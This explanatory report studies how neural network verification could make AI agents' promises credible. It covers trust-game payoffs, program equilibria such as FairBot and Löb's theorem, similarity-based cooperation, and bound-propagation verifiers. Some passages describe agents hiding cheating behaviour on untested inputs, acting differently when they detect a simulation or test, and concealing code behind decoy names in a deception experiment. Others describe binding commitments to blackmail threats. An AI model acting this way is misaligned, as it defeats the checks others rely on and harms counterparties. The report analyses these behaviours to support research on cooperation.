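# Neural network verification and binding commitments between AI agents

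## What one agent must know to rely on another's promise

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on every input in a given range. Commitment, an older subject in game theory, economics and political science, concerns how one party can limit its own future choices so that another can safely rely on it. The two subjects meet when an AI agent that runs on a neural network makes a promise, such as to pay on delivery or to erase confidential data after using it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software may have an advantage in promising to erase data, since people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will. The other agent has to decide whether to act on the promise, and that decision would depend much less on trust if a proof about the network could settle how the promising agent will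 behave.

### A trust game

Two agents meet once. The committing agent makes a promise about its future behaviour, for instance that it will pay for goods when they arrive. The counterparty must decide whether to rely on that promise and ship the goods. The payoffs are as follows, where L is what the counterparty loses if the promise proves worthless.

| What happens | Counterparty gets | Committing agent gets |
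|---|---|---|
| The counterparty declines | 1 | 1 |
| The counterparty deals, the committing agent keeps its promise | 3 | 3 |
| The counterparty deals, the committing agent breaks its promise | −L | 5 |

Once the goods are on their way, the committing agent gets 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. A counterparty that can work this out expects a breach and declines. Each then gets 1, though each could have had 3. Talking does not help, because an agent that means to cheat would make the same promise. Social scientists call this a commitment problem, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) stress in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that it can prevent cooperation even when both sides have full information about the game.

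Most counterparties are less certain than that. Let p be the chance that the committing agent breaks its promise. The counterparty's expected payoff from dealing is

3(1 − p) − Lp = 3 − (3 + L)p.

Declining brings 1, so dealing is the better choice when (3 + L)p is less than 2, that is, when

p < 2/(3 + L).

If L is 0, the threshold is two thirds, so dealing can be worthwhile even with an agent that is more likely than not to cheat. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2/1,003, or about one breach in 500. A record of a hundred kept promises would be more than enough evidence for the first bargain but far too little for the second.

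### Commitments, forecasts, reputations and threats

A commitment is binding when the agent that made it can no longer break it, or can break it only by accepting a prohibitive loss. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which leave the options in place but change their payoffs. An invading army that burns its boats is using a hard device, while a deposit forfeited on breach is a soft one.

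Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when other actors believe that the committing actor will follow through. Because beliefs can be wrong, a better standard for a counterparty with 1,000 at stake is that it has good reason to believe this. A commitment can be binding and still fail this test. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Leskelä writes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that Soviet policy was not to mention it much to outsiders, which defeats much of the purpose of a deterrent. Similarly, an agent in the trust game may have made a breach impossible, so that p is zero, but a counterparty that cannot see this will still decline.

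A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if the other party does, or has promised to do, something specified. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the condition matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the other will defect. If it binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues write that a single agent usually finds conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because it must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

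People often confuse commitments with other things that make behaviour predictable, such as forecasts. A forecast estimates p, the probability that an agent will keep its promise. Even an excellent forecast leaves the agent as free to cheat as before, and it becomes outdated if the agent's incentives change.

Reputation changes an agent's incentives because a good name is something it can lose. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral. But Leskelä argues that most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later, and that an agent has fewer future dealings to protect in a contest where one side may eliminate the others. Honesty in small matters is then poor evidence of honesty in large ones. If everybody discounts honesty at low stakes, though, fewer dishonest agents will bother to fake it, and a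 clean record regains some of its value as evidence. That effect seems unlikely to bring p below one in 500.

A threat of punishment can deter a breach by lowering the committing agent's payoff afterwards. In the game above a breach gains the agent 2, so a penalty of size F, imposed with probability q, deters it only if qF is greater than 2. Somebody must detect the breach and be able and willing to punish it, and their promise to do so may not be credible. Even if they do punish it, compensation cannot undo every harm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) also observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, though the companies behind it may be liable, and that a legal obligation would not by itself give the agent a reason to care.

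Verification instead leaves the rewards for cheating unchanged and tries to prove that the network will never select the cheating action in the situations the promise covers. Such a statement, about what an agent will do in every situation of a stated kind, is a behavioural guarantee. The proof gives the other agent good reason to believe the promise, but it does not bind the promising agent, which could still replace its network. To bind itself, the agent must fix the network and leave the decision to it.

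### What a verifier proves

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, f(x). It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a factor, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets these factors and constants, which are called the network's weights or parameters. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and determine the network's output for every possible input.

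A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation an agent may face. In a learned agent, the policy is often a neural network that takes a description of the situation as input and outputs a score for each available action. A counterparty that obtains the network's weights therefore has, in principle, complete information about the policy, but it may understand almost none of it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such policies as opaque vectors with millions of entries, which other agents cannot interpret.

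A verifier is a program that tries to get from the weights to a definite statement about behaviour. Its user supplies the network, a set X of inputs, and a property ψ that the output should have. The question, in the form that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives it, is whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

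An agent might promise to pay any invoice of up to 100 dollars once the goods have arrived. Suppose that, for delivered goods, its network maps the invoice amount a to a single score m(a), and the agent pays when the score is above zero. Then X is the set of all amounts from 0 to 100, and ψ is the statement that the score is positive. X covers only invoices for delivered goods, which accounts for the condition in the promise. Other conditional commitments fit the general form in the same way, as long as the network's input records whether the condition holds.

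Now let the score be

m(a) = 1 − 4 × [max(0, a − 73) − 2 × max(0, a − 73.5) + max(0, a − 74)].

This network has only three neurons in its middle layer. At every whole-dollar amount the bracket equals zero and the score is 1, so a tester who tries all 101 whole-dollar invoices will see the agent pay every one. At 73.50 the bracket equals 0.5, the score is −1, and the agent keeps the money. It does the same for every amount from 73.25 to 73.75. A proof has to cover all of X, not just the inputs a tester thought to try, so a proof attempt on this network would fail and could turn up one of the bad amounts.

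An honest agent would have a gap of this kind only by accident, and more tests might well find it, but a committing agent that wants to cheat can put the gap wherever the tester is not looking. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, each player hands its decision to a program, and each program gets some information, possibly very little, about the other. A player has undetectable deviations if, in any situation, it can swap in a program that looks the same to the other side and takes whatever action the player likes. They prove that when both players can do this, the stable outcomes (without randomised choices) are exactly those of the original game without inspection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give testing as an example of inspection that permits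 such swaps, since an agent can deviate freely on every input outside the test set. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell the real interaction from a test.

How far a counterparty can rely on a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return no verdict. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) traces this to a trade-off between exactness and speed. An exact answer is possible in principle for networks and properties built from straight-line pieces, like the payment example. To save time, many tools instead compute bounds that are sure to contain the output, and if the bounds are too loose, the tool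 can't tell whether the property holds.

Soundness protects the counterparty, which stands to lose L if it accepts a false proof. Incompleteness mostly hurts the committing agent, which may lose the deal because it can't get a proof, even if its network would keep the promise every time.

### Four conditions

For a verifier's answer to do the work of a credible commitment, four things have to be true.

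1. **A verifier can handle the network.** According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the exact problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. In the worst case, every known exact method can need time that explodes as the network grows.

2. **The promise can be written as a property.** "Pay any invoice up to 100 dollars" translates easily. "Negotiate in good faith" does not come with a set of inputs and a test on outputs, and a proof of some nearby statement may leave the part that matters uncovered.

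3. **The counterparty can check the result.** If the committing agent runs the verifier itself and reports success, the counterparty has received a second promise in support of the first. Checking may also require access to weights that the committing agent would rather keep secret.

4. **The verified network is the one that acts, and its outputs settle what was promised.** The committing agent could show one network and run another. Even the right network may compute slightly different numbers on real hardware, which rounds, than it does in the proof. And a network that always outputs "pay" is of little use if the agent has already emptied the account. Leskelä raises this last worry about transparent agents in general: an agent might rearrange something in its surroundings before anyone inspects it.

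The counterparty will notice only some failures of these conditions. If the network is too large for the verifier, no proof arrives, so the counterparty declines and gets 1. If the promise is badly stated, the check is faulty or the network has been switched, the counterparty still receives what looks like a good proof and goes ahead with the deal. Against an agent that will exploit any opening, p is the sum of the chances of these three failures. With L at 1,000, p must be less than one in 500, so if the three are equally likely, each must stay below about one in 1,500.

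No body of work yet connects neural network verification with commitment between agents. Verification is an established field with a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams working on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. But researchers in the field most often study local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input, such as an image, do not change the label that the network assigns. Hammond and colleagues write that agents reading one another's code has "yet to find practical applications". Lin and colleagues likewise find that program equilibrium, the theory of games between programs that can read each other, is largely disconnected from modern machine learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists a related open problem, which is that mechanism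 design (the study of rules that steer self-interested agents) and cryptographic proofs that a network was run correctly have developed independently.

Some recent work comes close to verifying the commitments of neural network agents. Ciliberto and colleagues enforce commitments by proof, but they check each action without examining the agent's internals. Duclaux and colleagues say model weights can serve as commitment devices, but the programs they analyse are short pieces of symbolic code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, let players choose numerical parameters instead of code and assume that each player sees all of the other's parameters. They leave to future work the case in which an agent discloses only "certifiable properties" of its parameters, where a verifier would be useful.

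## Agents that read each other's code before acting

In the trust game, only one side makes a promise. When two agents act simultaneously, each may want to cooperate only if the other does, and then each agent's promise depends on the other's. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied this problem by treating the agents as computer programs that can read each other's code before acting.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

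The payoffs below make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell goes to Agent 1, the second to Agent 2.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this one-shot game, the agents choose simultaneously and never meet again. Whatever the other does, each agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

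In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program receives the text of the other program and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one. Mutual cooperation becomes possible if both players submit the following program:

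*Cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to this code. Otherwise defect.*

If both players submit this program, each copy recognises the other and cooperates, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program is a conditional commitment that the other player can read, and it is binding because the player who submits it has handed the decision over to it.

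*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies. The test is fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behavior. A list of approved programs would help only with opponents that the programmer thought of in advance.

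### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than comparing the programs' texts. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs, because numbers can encode a program's text and the steps of its run. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

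Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This outcome is hard to predict because each program's behaviour depends on a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would defect.

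The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In the notation used here, □X means "there is a proof of X". The theorem is that if the axioms prove □X → X ("if X is provable, then X is true"), they also prove X.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The derivation has five steps.

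1. By the way FairBot works, □B → A and □A → B. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this from the axioms.
2. If there are proofs of both A and B, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of X. So the axioms prove "A and B".

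A proof that each program cooperates therefore exists, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose the axioms prove □X → X, meaning that if X is provable, then X is true. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then X is true". Assume that S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then X is true" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S. The axioms also prove that S is provable, because any proof can be checked within the system. Together these give a proof of X, so X is true by □X → X. Therefore, if S is provable, then X is true. This is equivalent to S, so the argument proves S, and X follows.

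FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. This rule selects between mutual cooperation and mutual defection when two FairBots play each other. The statement "both cooperate" can be self-fulfilling, because finding a proof of it leads both to cooperate. A proof of defection would have no effect, because FairBot never looks for one.

Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For this proof it needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, one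 PrudentBot could not prove that another defects against such a program, so the two would not cooperate.

A program that searches all possible proofs never stops if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so a program that has to act must limit the length of the proofs it reads. It isn't obvious that Löb's argument still works with such a limit, but Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem that shows it does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose the axioms prove that, for every large enough k, a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true. If f grows faster than the logarithm of k, the axioms prove p(k) for every k beyond some threshold. Critch and colleagues apply this to a bounded FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate with each other if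 k is large enough. The result also covers programs that randomise. If each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q when it finds one, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% for q = 0.99.

Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs start with the known proof of mutual cooperation, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a more flexible version with existing proof software, but they leave building one as an open problem.

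### Simulation with a random stop

A program could also predict its opponent's action by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution uses randomness to end the simulations. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code, passing in its own code as input, and copies the resulting action.

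When two such programs play each other, each run in the chain has probability ε of being the last. The chance that the chain has more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, and the average number of runs is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and only about 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so both programs cooperate every time.

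To see whether cheating pays, suppose the opponent instead cooperates with some probability c. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the table above, an agent gets 3 when the other cooperates plus 1 when it defects itself, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

The opponent's expected payoff rises with c, its probability of cooperating, whenever ε is below two thirds. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets 1.15, while one that always cooperates gets 3. At that setting, a defector exploits the simulating program 5% of the time because of its random stop, but never exploits FairBot.

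*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs using the two repairs cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proven statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the simulation method to three or more players. It also shows that, without a shared source of random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs reading each other's code can sustain in general.

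Simulation also assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. This holds in Tennenholtz's setting because the opponent's only input is the code it reads. An agent on a real network might notice a difference in timing or a missing bank connection, and cooperate only in the simulation.

### What changes when the programs are neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and two agents could exchange weights as easily as code. Two copies of the same released model could use CliqueBot's test today by checking that their weight files are identical. Training either copy for one more step would make the files differ, and the test would fail.

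Getting one network to respond sensibly to the weights of another is much harder. Lin and colleagues describe two obstacles. If network A takes network B's weights as input, A has to grow, and B must then grow to read the larger A. Weights are also a poor guide to behaviour, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the order of the weights without changing what the network does, and two training runs can produce similar behaviour from very different weights. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, add that successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs, whereas here at least one network must read something as large as itself. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks under full transparency. The one published learning experiment they cite, by Adrian Hutter in 2020, fixed the structure of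 the programs in advance and left only a few parameters to learn. Ordinary training still failed to find cooperation, but methods that account for how the opponent learns succeeded.

A verifier can prove a property of a neural network without anybody understanding the network's weights, but it may be unable to prove even simple properties when the network is large. A verifier also checks a fixed function, whereas FairBot has to work out what an opponent will do when the opponent's action depends on what it can prove about FairBot. Standard network verifiers bound the numbers that flow through layers of neurons. They cannot express "there is a proof that the other agent cooperates", so they cannot carry out the steps that lead to Löb's theorem.

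One could wrap each network in a small program that searches for proofs. The wrapper would then make the decision, and the proof of cooperation would be about the wrapper.

### Two ways out of the circle

The circularity disappears if one agent makes a promise that does not depend on the other's code. Such a promise is enough in the trust game, because proving that the committing agent will pay on delivery requires no proof about the other agent.

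In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate only encourages the other agent to defect. But if the agents can move in turn, Agent 1 can offer to go second and promise to copy Agent 2's move. That promise is a property of Agent 1's network alone. Agent 2 then chooses between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Many trades can work this way, with delivery first and payment afterwards. This arrangement doesn't work when both agents must act before either can see what the other has done.

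When agents move simultaneously, both can condition their moves on a simple shared test. Suppose each network has an extra input z, which is 1 if the opponent has passed the test and 0 otherwise. To pass, a network must provably cooperate whenever z is 1. This is an ordinary property that depends only on the network's own weights. If both networks also defect when z is 0, neither side gains by switching. If a network fails the test, its opponent defects, and the network that failed gets at most 1. A network that passes cooperates with any opponent that has also passed, and gets 3. FairBot has to determine what its opponent will actually do, while this test only checks how the opponent would respond to a pass. However, both sides must adopt the same test in advance, and whatever runs the verifier and sets z becomes part of the trusted base, the set of things that must work correctly for the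 guarantee to hold.

Oesterheld and colleagues study a less precise shared test that needs no proof. Each agent sees a single number that measures how much the two policies differ, plus some noise, and can cooperate when the number is low. In their simplest example, a policy is a threshold θ. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is at most its own θ.

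If both agents choose θ = 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If Agent 1 instead lowers its threshold to 1 − t, with t no more than one half, the gap becomes t and Agent 1 defects with probability 2t. Agent 2 also sees the gap, however small, and defects with probability t. Agent 1's payoff is then 3(1 − t) + 2t = 3 − t, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping θ = 1.

The researchers prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support every outcome that full transparency supports, meaning any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. They also tested the idea on neural networks, which had to learn complicated functions for cooperating and defecting. The measure of difference was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on sampled inputs, plus noise. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to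 each player and mutual defection −5. When the researchers trained the two networks in turn, each to do its best against the other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. They then pretrained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random opponents. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other.

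Like any test, averaging over sampled inputs leaves behaviour on other inputs unchecked. Similarity also does not guarantee a stable outcome in every game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models similarity by assuming that when one player deviates, each other player makes the same change with some probability b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector would expect a payoff of b + 4(1 − b), so cooperation holds if b is at least one third. But the paper constructs a symmetric two-player game that has no equilibrium of this type for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

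### Language models as readers of code

Programs used to be bad at analysing one another. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The programs that tried to analyse their opponents did so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

Language models can often predict how a program will behave by reading its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string, so it was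 not just relying on labels. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better. But if one in eight favourable readings were wrong, which is close to o4-mini's overall error rate, the counterparty in the trust game should deal only when its possible loss L is below 13. These strategies were also not written to fool a reader, and code that was might be misread more often.

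In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the agents submitted programs that played a ten-round game. The agents saw the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's current code as they ran. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped.

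The deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents, and all three types (cooperative, deceptive and plain score-maximising) generally did best against cooperative agents. One deceptive agent planned to use a decoy function and harmless-sounding names to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. The program it submitted lacked the decoy but kept the routine, under names such as "score_after". In simulations of which types would spread through a population, cooperative and deceptive agents each held a stable position in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain score-maximisers took over in a game of collecting coins on a grid.

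The results are weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents could respond to what had already happened. Repeated play can sustain cooperation without access to code. A smaller test has the same problem. In it, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that judged how similar the opponent's code was to their own. These programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, but simple reciprocity could also produce that rate over 20 rounds.

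Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write the best response it could find to an opponent's code, then revise that response using the scores and any error messages. In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, performance varied widely and got worse in later steps. All of these games reward the agents together, so neither agent gains by breaking a promise. The experiments therefore test whether a model can adapt to another agent's code, but not whether it could rely on that code if the other agent had a reason to cheat.

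Glass uses neither repeated play nor code. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short text in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model makes this choice by applying the dictator's text to the recipient's text. Players get diminishing returns from money, so receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. Each of nine strategies played as dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

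The Mirror strategy, which shares with those who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. When Glass repeated them with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

When Mirror meets another Mirror, each agent's action again depends on the other's, and the text is consistent with both sharing and taking. In the corresponding case for FairBot, Löb's theorem implies that the two agents cooperate. Here the judging model decided on sharing, apparently because it interpreted a reciprocal rule as intended to produce cooperation. That interpretation is reasonable, but a counterparty that relies on it is trusting the judging model as well as the strategy.

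### Unexpected defections and credible threats

People who can read all of an agent's code may still not know what it will do. Critch and colleagues show this with a program that looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, though most people would expect them to cooperate. Let D be the statement that the program defects against its copy. A proof of D would make the program defect, so □D → D, and D is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. The same argument shows that two FairBots cooperate. The outcome when the friendly program meets a bounded FairBot is an open problem, but Critch and colleagues conjecture that the friendly program cooperates and FairBot defects.

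They reply that designers who expect others to read their agents' code should build agents that defect by default and cooperate only if they can prove that the other agent will cooperate. A bounded FairBot then also rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, and defects against those whose code is too tangled to analyse. Large neural networks would fall into the second group however cooperative they were. The counterexamples are less of a problem for the shared test on z, because no agent has to prove anything there about what another agent can prove.

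Another objection is that agents can bind themselves to threats just as well as to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Agent 2 could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and never with any other. Agent 1 gets 1.2 if it submits the program that always cooperates and at most 1 if it submits any other. In the first case, Agent 2 then gets 3.6, more than it could earn from fair cooperation. Games between agents that can read each other's code have many equilibria, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that some are much worse for some or all players than the equilibria of the original game.

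Outright blackmail has the same structure. Suppose an agent demands money and threatens to publish stolen data, although publishing would lower its own payoff by 1. Without a commitment, the victim can refuse to pay and expect the agent not to publish. But the property "publish if no payment has arrived" is as easy to state as "pay if the goods have arrived", and a verifier that can prove one can probably prove the other.

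A potential victim can also bind itself. If its network provably never pays blackmailers, and a would-be blackmailer learns this before committing itself, the threat is pointless. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first, and if they bind themselves to incompatible policies at the same time, the blackmailer publishes the data and nobody gets paid. Similarity tests offer some protection, because a program that makes an extortionate demand looks nothing like one that gives in to it. For a class of symmetric games that includes this Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions on the measure of difference, any equilibrium that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other gives both the same payoff. The result does not apply to blackmail, where the two players are not in symmetric positions.

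Commitments to punish can also conflict when neither agent sets out to exploit the other. Two strategies in Glass's tournament share with cooperators and take from exploiters. One also takes from players who share with everyone, on the grounds that they help exploiters survive. The other protects those players by taking from anyone who would take from them. When the two strategies meet, each takes from the other, and together they get about 40% less than if they had shared. Yet in Glass's population model, total welfare differs by only 0.3% depending on which of the two prevails.

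## How a verifier proves something about a neural network

An agent that promises to pay on delivery, or to cooperate with any opponent that has passed a shared test, needs a proof about its own network. The leading verifiers look for such a proof by computing bounds on the network's output. If the agent has promised that an output will never exceed 1.2, it is enough for a verifier to show that the output never exceeds 1.

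### A promise about a shared stock

Suppose two agents draw on a shared stock. One agent's network has two inputs, the size of the stock, x₁, and the other agent's claim on it, x₂, each between 0 and 1. The network computes

z = x₁ − x₂

d = z + 1 − 2·ReLU(z)

and the agent demands d units. ReLU(z), short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z) from the payment example. The agent has promised that d will never exceed 1.2. The rule is not a sensible way to share anything, but it is small enough to verify by hand.

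A person can see that the agent will keep this promise. If z is positive, d = 1 − z, and if z is negative, d = 1 + z, so d is at most 1. One ReLU gives two cases to check. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers first try to bound all the cases at once.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, working from the inputs to the output. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the bounds on its output are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

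In the example, z lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on d combines the largest z with the smallest ReLU(z), which gives 1 + 1 − 2·0 = 2. This is more than 1.2, so the result is inconclusive. No input makes d equal 2, because z would have to be 1 while ReLU(z) was 0. The interval method allows this combination because it treats z and ReLU(z) as independent, although ReLU(z) is computed from z.

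*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a formula for the calculation that shows why it is so loose. If the values entering a layer have centre μ and radius r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, the values leaving it have centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r. Because of the absolute value, uncertainties always add up, even where the true values would cancel. The error can grow quickly with depth. An experiment in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* replaced a more precise method with intervals inside parts of some digit-recognition networks. The final bounds moved by between 4 and 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by more than 700 in one with six.

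### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of where each number came from by bounding the output with a linear function of the inputs. ReLU is the only obstacle, since everything else in such a network is already linear. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) equals z, and if u is at most 0, it equals 0. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable, and CROWN encloses its ReLU between two straight lines:

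αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The method works backwards from the output (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Beta-CROWN*, 2021). It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with one of its two bounding lines, choosing the one that keeps the bound valid. It then rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The maximum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input goes to one end of its range.

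In the example, ReLU(z) has the factor −2, so an upper bound on d needs the lower line:

d ≤ z + 1 − 2αz = 1 + (1 − 2α)(x₁ − x₂).

With α = 0, the right side is 1 + x₁ − x₂, which reaches 2 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. With α = 1, it is 1 − x₁ + x₂, which reaches 2 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so neither slope gives a tighter bound than the intervals did.

The same lines give a much better lower bound on d. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so d ≥ z + 1 − (z + 1) = 0. This proves that the agent never makes a negative demand, whereas intervals give a lower bound of only −2.

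### Choosing the slopes

For a slope α, the upper bound on d is 1 + |1 − 2α|. At α = 0.5 the bound falls to 1, which proves the promise. Any slope between 0.4 and 0.6 would also have proved it.

α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. It starts with some value for each slope and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that tightens the bound, much as training nudges a network's weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a search that stops early may miss a proof but cannot produce a false one.

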